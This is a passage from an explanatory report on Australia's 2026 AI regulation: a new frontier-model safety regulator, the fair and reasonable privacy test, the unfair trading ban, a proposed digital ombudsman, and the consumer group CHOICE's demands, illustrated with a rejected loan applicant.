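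The regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government has not said how large. The review also recommended considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches. Mills (2026) adds in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that the government has raised the idea of a new offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm, but has not published a draft.

OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain. She said copyright licensing was the main barrier to training models there. Local training would give the regulator people to question and assets to pursue. But the regulator also has some leverage because companies that want to keep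 selling to Australian customers have a reason to comply.

The government plans to include the duties in the same AI Standards legislation as the rules on data centres and copyright. In July, Albanese was aiming to introduce that legislation to Parliament in early 2027. On the day of the November announcement, EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had not set a date. Two parliamentary committees examining AI and data centres were due to report later that month, and their findings could affect the bill.

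### How the new scheme differs from the guardrails

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Scheme announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including general-purpose models | Developers of the most advanced models that operate in Australia |
| Which harms | Harm to individuals' rights, health, safety or legal position, and to groups, society and the environment | Serious risks from frontier models, with an emphasis on security |
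| Who enforces | Existing regulators under options 1 and 2, with a new or expanded AI regulator added under option 3 | A new AI safety regulator |
| When duties apply | Before release and during use | During development and deployment, and after an incident |

The rules in both the 2024 proposal and the new scheme apply mostly before harm occurs, but the new scheme covers only a few powerful models. Australia still relies mainly on technology-neutral laws for most other AI, including many general-purpose models that the 2024 proposal would have covered.

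The two sets of duties overlap on risk management, security and testing. The November list has no equivalent of guardrails 5 to 7, which cover human oversight, disclosure and complaints. Leaving these out makes some sense for rules aimed at developers, who rarely deal with the people affected by a decision. But the 2026 scheme puts no duties on the deployers who deal with those people.

The scheme therefore changes very little for a rejected loan applicant. The lender and the rental agencies would have no new duties because they are deployers, and the software company would have none because a credit-scoring model is not a frontier model. If the lender had instead built its system on a frontier language model, that model's developer would have to manage its serious risks. A biased loan decision probably would not be among them, since the scheme is a response to cyber incidents and dangerous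 model behaviour.

ASIC can still enforce credit law against the lender, and tenancy law still applies to the agencies. The software company is still in the gap that ASIC said an AI Act would probably close. The consultant Neely (2026) warns in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that businesses never feel urgency under a piecemeal regime, because each measure looks narrow. The next measure will reach many deployers, though. From 10 December 2026, a lender covered by the Privacy Act must explain in its privacy policy how it uses personal information in substantially automated decisions.

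## What happened to the consumer protections CHOICE wanted alongside the Act?

CHOICE's last three recommendations, on privacy law, consumer law and complaints, have made more progress than its proposed AI Act. Parliament has passed a ban on unfair trading practices that starts in July 2027, and the government has drafted the privacy test that CHOICE wanted. Australia still has no general safety provision or digital ombudsman.

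### A fair and reasonable test for personal data

Recommendation 7 was to reform the Privacy Act 1988, in particular by adding a "fair and reasonable use" test. Guardrail 3 would have made developers check the origin of their training data, but a developer could do that and still use data it should not have collected. CHOICE thought the guardrail might be inadequate unless businesses also had a basic obligation to collect data responsibly.

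CHOICE mainly objected to companies that did not ask permission to use people's data. It cited a Guardian report that Meta's AI was scraping users' photos and posts, and that Europeans could opt out but Australians could not. CHOICE did not explain why consent alone would be too weak a safeguard, but the loan-scoring example suggests a reason. An applicant who needs credit has little choice and will usually tick whatever box the lender provides, including one that lets the software company train its model on the applicant's bank records. A fair and reasonable test would make the businesses justify that use even if the applicant had consented.

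The government has moved slowly on privacy. A review published in February 2023 made 116 proposals, and a 2024 Act dealt with 23 of them, according to Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026). The 2024 Act let people sue over serious invasions of privacy. It also created the disclosure duty that starts on 10 December 2026. According to Wotton Kearney's *Australian Privacy Act Reforms* (2026), the duty covers automated decisions that significantly affect a person's rights or interests. Refusing a loan would probably qualify. But the duty is much weaker than guardrails 6 and 7, because a lender can meet it with a general statement in its privacy policy, without telling a particular applicant that their refusal was automated or letting them challenge it.

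The government included the fair and reasonable test in a second draft bill, released on 31 August 2026. The test would replace the current rules on collecting, using and disclosing personal information, and the bill sets out seven factors for applying it, according to A&O Shearman's *New rules of engagement* (2026). Businesses would still need consent to collect sensitive information or to trade personal information. But all collection, use and disclosure would have to be fair and reasonable, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform* (2026), so consent alone would presumably no longer be enough.

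IDM's *Australia is eyeing a world‑first 'fair and reasonable' test* (2026) suggests that the test could bypass many of the loopholes companies use to justify what they do with data. How many it bypasses will depend on how the regulator and the courts weigh the seven factors. Businesses would also lose some certainty, because it is easier to establish whether a customer agreed than whether a use was fair.

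The public had until 18 September to comment. In October 2026, CHOICE still called the reforms "proposed" in *Sign the petition for safe, fair and accountable AI*. It wanted them to apply to businesses of every type and size, which suggests it expects the bill to leave some out.

### The ban on unfair trading

Recommendation 8 called for adding a ban on unfair trading practices and a general safety provision to the Australian Consumer Law (ACL). The ACL already prohibited misleading and unconscionable conduct, but some harmful practices were neither. For example, a business might leave out information that matters to a buyer. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026) explains that it can be hard to prove an omission misled anyone, and that the threshold for unconscionable conduct is high.

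In *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), a joint submission to the Treasury dated 19 November 2024, CHOICE and five other consumer groups described how businesses could use AI to exploit this gap. They wanted the ban to stop businesses from using AI to set discriminatory prices, or from forcing customers to deal with a chatbot to get help. The government had already announced a ban by then, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had pointed out the gap for years, so it is hard to say how much influence CHOICE had.

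Parliament passed the ban on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026). A business breaks the law if it does both of these things:

- manipulates a consumer, or unreasonably distorts the environment in which the consumer makes a decision;
- causes the consumer detriment, or is likely to.

Detriment can include wasted time as well as lost money. Because likely detriment is enough, the ACCC can act before anyone has suffered harm. The same law requires businesses to show transaction fees upfront and make subscriptions easy to cancel.

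The ban should catch some of the practices that worried the consumer groups. A company that used a chatbot to keep customers from claiming refunds could be in breach, because the law lists impeding a consumer's legal rights as an example of unfair trading. The government's explanatory memorandum says manipulation need not involve dishonesty, so the ban should be easier to enforce than CHOICE's proposed prohibition on "intentionally manipulative" AI.

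Personalised pricing is a harder case. In 2020 CHOICE found that the dating app Tinder charged older Australians more. Charging someone more is not in itself manipulation, but hiding how the company set the price might count as failing to disclose material information. If so, a company could perhaps comply by disclosing the practice without ending it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Dark patterns to face the light of day* (2026) noted that the February draft had no specific ban on dynamic pricing, and CPRC asked for rules on it or at least a timetable.

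According to the Parliamentary Library, the industry association Ai Group wanted the draft to limit detriment to material financial loss, because otherwise a court might later find ordinary marketing unlawful. CPRC and other consumer groups complained that the draft had no general ban on unfair conduct and that it focused on the sale rather than on problems afterwards. Their first complaint is especially relevant to AI because a business using a biased model can treat someone unfairly without manipulating them or affecting any choice they make.

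The ban does not cover financial services, so it would not help the rejected loan applicant. The Australian Banking Association had warned that the sector already faced overlapping laws. The government's consultation on extending the ban to finance closed on 10 July 2026. In October, CHOICE was still asking for the extension.

### The general safety provision and Treasury's review

A general safety provision would require businesses to make sure what they supply is safe, instead of leaving regulators to set standards or order recalls one product at a time. The existing product safety rules apply only to goods, and AI blurs the line between goods and services. CHOICE and its partners wanted the provision to cover everyone in the AI supply chain and to include non-physical harm, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

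CHOICE used the United Kingdom's product safety regime as its model, but also cited a 2021 British government study that found it was unclear whether the regime covered software. This left doubts about products that change after sale through updates or self-learning. An Australian version would have needed to resolve this uncertainty.

The groups made eight other recommendations. They wanted the ACCC to be able to seek penalties when businesses ignore consumer guarantees, the automatic rights to a product that works and matches its description. Customers currently have to enforce most of these rights themselves. They also pointed to an EU proposal that would require courts to presume an AI system caused the damage if its operator had failed in its duty of care, unless the operator showed otherwise. A similar rule in Australia would have eased the problem of proof that the Department of Industry,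 Science and Resources identified in 2024.

AFIA, the finance industry body, took the opposite view. In its submission to the review, *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, it argued that the existing rules on transparency and fairness were sufficient without amendments specific to AI.

Treasury largely agreed with industry. The main finding of its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* is that the ACL, combined with other laws, can still protect consumers of AI products. The government proposed only "a handful of minor changes" to make the rules clearer, according to Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). MLex's *Australian consumers well-protected from risks of AI-enabled goods, report finds* (2025) reports that Treasury judged Australia's protections to be as strong as those of the EU, the United Kingdom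 and Singapore, or in some cases stronger.

The consumer groups had accepted part of this. They thought the ACL already covered false claims about AI, and probably bad recommendations from virtual assistants too. They mainly complained that the law had gaps for all products, and that AI would make those gaps more harmful. The government's assurance that AI products have the same protections as traditional ones does not address that complaint. Seven weeks after releasing the review, the government decided to go ahead with the unfair trading ban, which fills one of the gaps. The 2026 legislation did not include a general safety provision.

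### The digital ombudsman

In Recommendation 9, CHOICE proposed an ombudsman to take complaints about digital services, including AI. Suppose a rental agency's scoring model ranks a prospective tenant last. The tenant may suspect a breach of privacy, unlawful discrimination or a breach of consumer law, each of which could fall to a different regulator. The tenant would instead complain to the ombudsman, which would refer the case to the right body where appropriate.

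By November 2024 CHOICE and the other groups wanted a stronger scheme that could also decide on remedies and compensation, and make businesses hand over information about a complaint. The power to get information would be valuable in AI cases, because a person usually cannot see how a model reached its decision. But a scheme that decides cases could overlap with existing ones. The rejected borrower can already use the independent complaints scheme that lenders must belong to, and CHOICE did not explain how the two schemes would divide the work.

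The ACCC supports a narrower version, an external body to resolve disputes about digital platforms, and backed it again in June 2025 in the final report of its five-year inquiry into those platforms. That body could help someone in a dispute with a social network, but not a tenant turned away by a rental agency. The government has set up neither version, and CHOICE was still warning in its October 2026 petition that people have few ways to get help when digital services go wrong.

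### The July 2026 priorities

According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the government's list of five AI consumer safety priorities dates from 20 July 2026, five days after Albanese's speech on AI standards. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* includes privacy reform, AI safety at work and a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. The other two priorities are closer to CHOICE's concerns about products and prices.

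One of these protections was a digital duty of care, which the government said would make AI companies design their services to be safe and deal with potential harm in advance. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament had passed the law, which requires online service providers to take measures to keep users safe. The law is the closest Australia has come to the general safety provision, since it is meant to prevent harm and applies to services, but it is narrower. The consumer groups also wanted the provision to cover household appliances that injure people, and a duty on online services would not obviously extend to those, or to a scoring model that a lender uses internally.

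The other area was consumer law, where the government promised only to "examine options" on surveillance pricing and agentic commerce. Surveillance pricing means using personal data to charge each customer a different price. For example, a travel site might use someone's browsing to work out how much they would pay for a flight. Agentic commerce means shopping through AI agents that choose and buy things for their users. The unfair trading ban prohibits manipulating "the consumer", so if a website tricks a shopper's AI agent into choosing a worse deal, a court might have to decide whether the site manipulated the shopper.

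In *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, the legal researcher Fraser (2026) objected that most of the list was old policies the government had neglected for months or years. In 2024 the government had committed to the duty of care and to consulting on the second round of privacy reform, and the Robodebt royal commission had recommended rules for automated decisions in July 2023. Fraser also found it hard to reconcile the new interest in consumer risks with Treasury's finding that the law was basically adequate.

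Fraser was right about the delays, but the government then moved faster on two of the five priorities. It released the draft privacy bill within six weeks, and Parliament passed the duty of care about four months after the announcement. His other criticism, that nobody was clearly responsible for coordinating the policies, is harder to dismiss. Four ministers lead the five priorities, and Fraser could not tell whether the new Office of AI would be involved.

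### CHOICE's position in October 2026

CHOICE published a new survey on AI in October 2026, and Kollmorgen (2026) reported in *Not impressed* that fewer than one in ten Australians thought AI was improving products and services. According to an alternative title on the same web page, nine in ten think AI is *not* improving them, but the two claims are equivalent only if nobody was undecided. The survey result measures dissatisfaction with AI products, not which laws people want.

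In the petition, CHOICE called for six measures:

- a ban on using personal information to set individual prices;
- privacy reforms that apply to businesses of any type or size;
- adding AI chatbots, email, organic search, online marketplaces and dating apps to the Scams Prevention Framework, a new set of rules against scams;
- more resources for the ACCC to tackle misuse of AI against consumers;
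- a way to get fair and timely help with problems in digital services;
- extending the unfair trading ban to financial services.

The list contains neither an AI Act nor an AI Commissioner. Four of the six measures would build on work the government had already begun: the privacy bill, the scams framework, the unfair trading ban and the promised look at surveillance pricing. The other two, more money for the ACCC and a route to redress, were in the 2024 joint submission.

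CHOICE has clearly changed its emphasis, but the petition does not show that it has given up on an Act. CHOICE called these six the "key changes", and it left out other causes that it still pursues, such as product safety. In mid-2026 it lodged a formal "super complaint" with the ACCC about unsafe products sold through online marketplaces. But CHOICE was not campaigning prominently for an Act between late 2025 and mid-2026, since none of the 35 headlines on its list of media releases from those months mentioned an AI Act or the National AI Plan.

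CHOICE warned in the petition that automated loan approvals could make it harder for women to get credit, but none of the six measures on the narrower list would require anyone to test a lender's model before it was used, as guardrail 4 would have. Extending the unfair trading ban to lenders would deal with manipulation rather than bias. The privacy bill might help if a regulator decided that a biased use of personal data was not fair and reasonable, but someone would first have to discover the bias.
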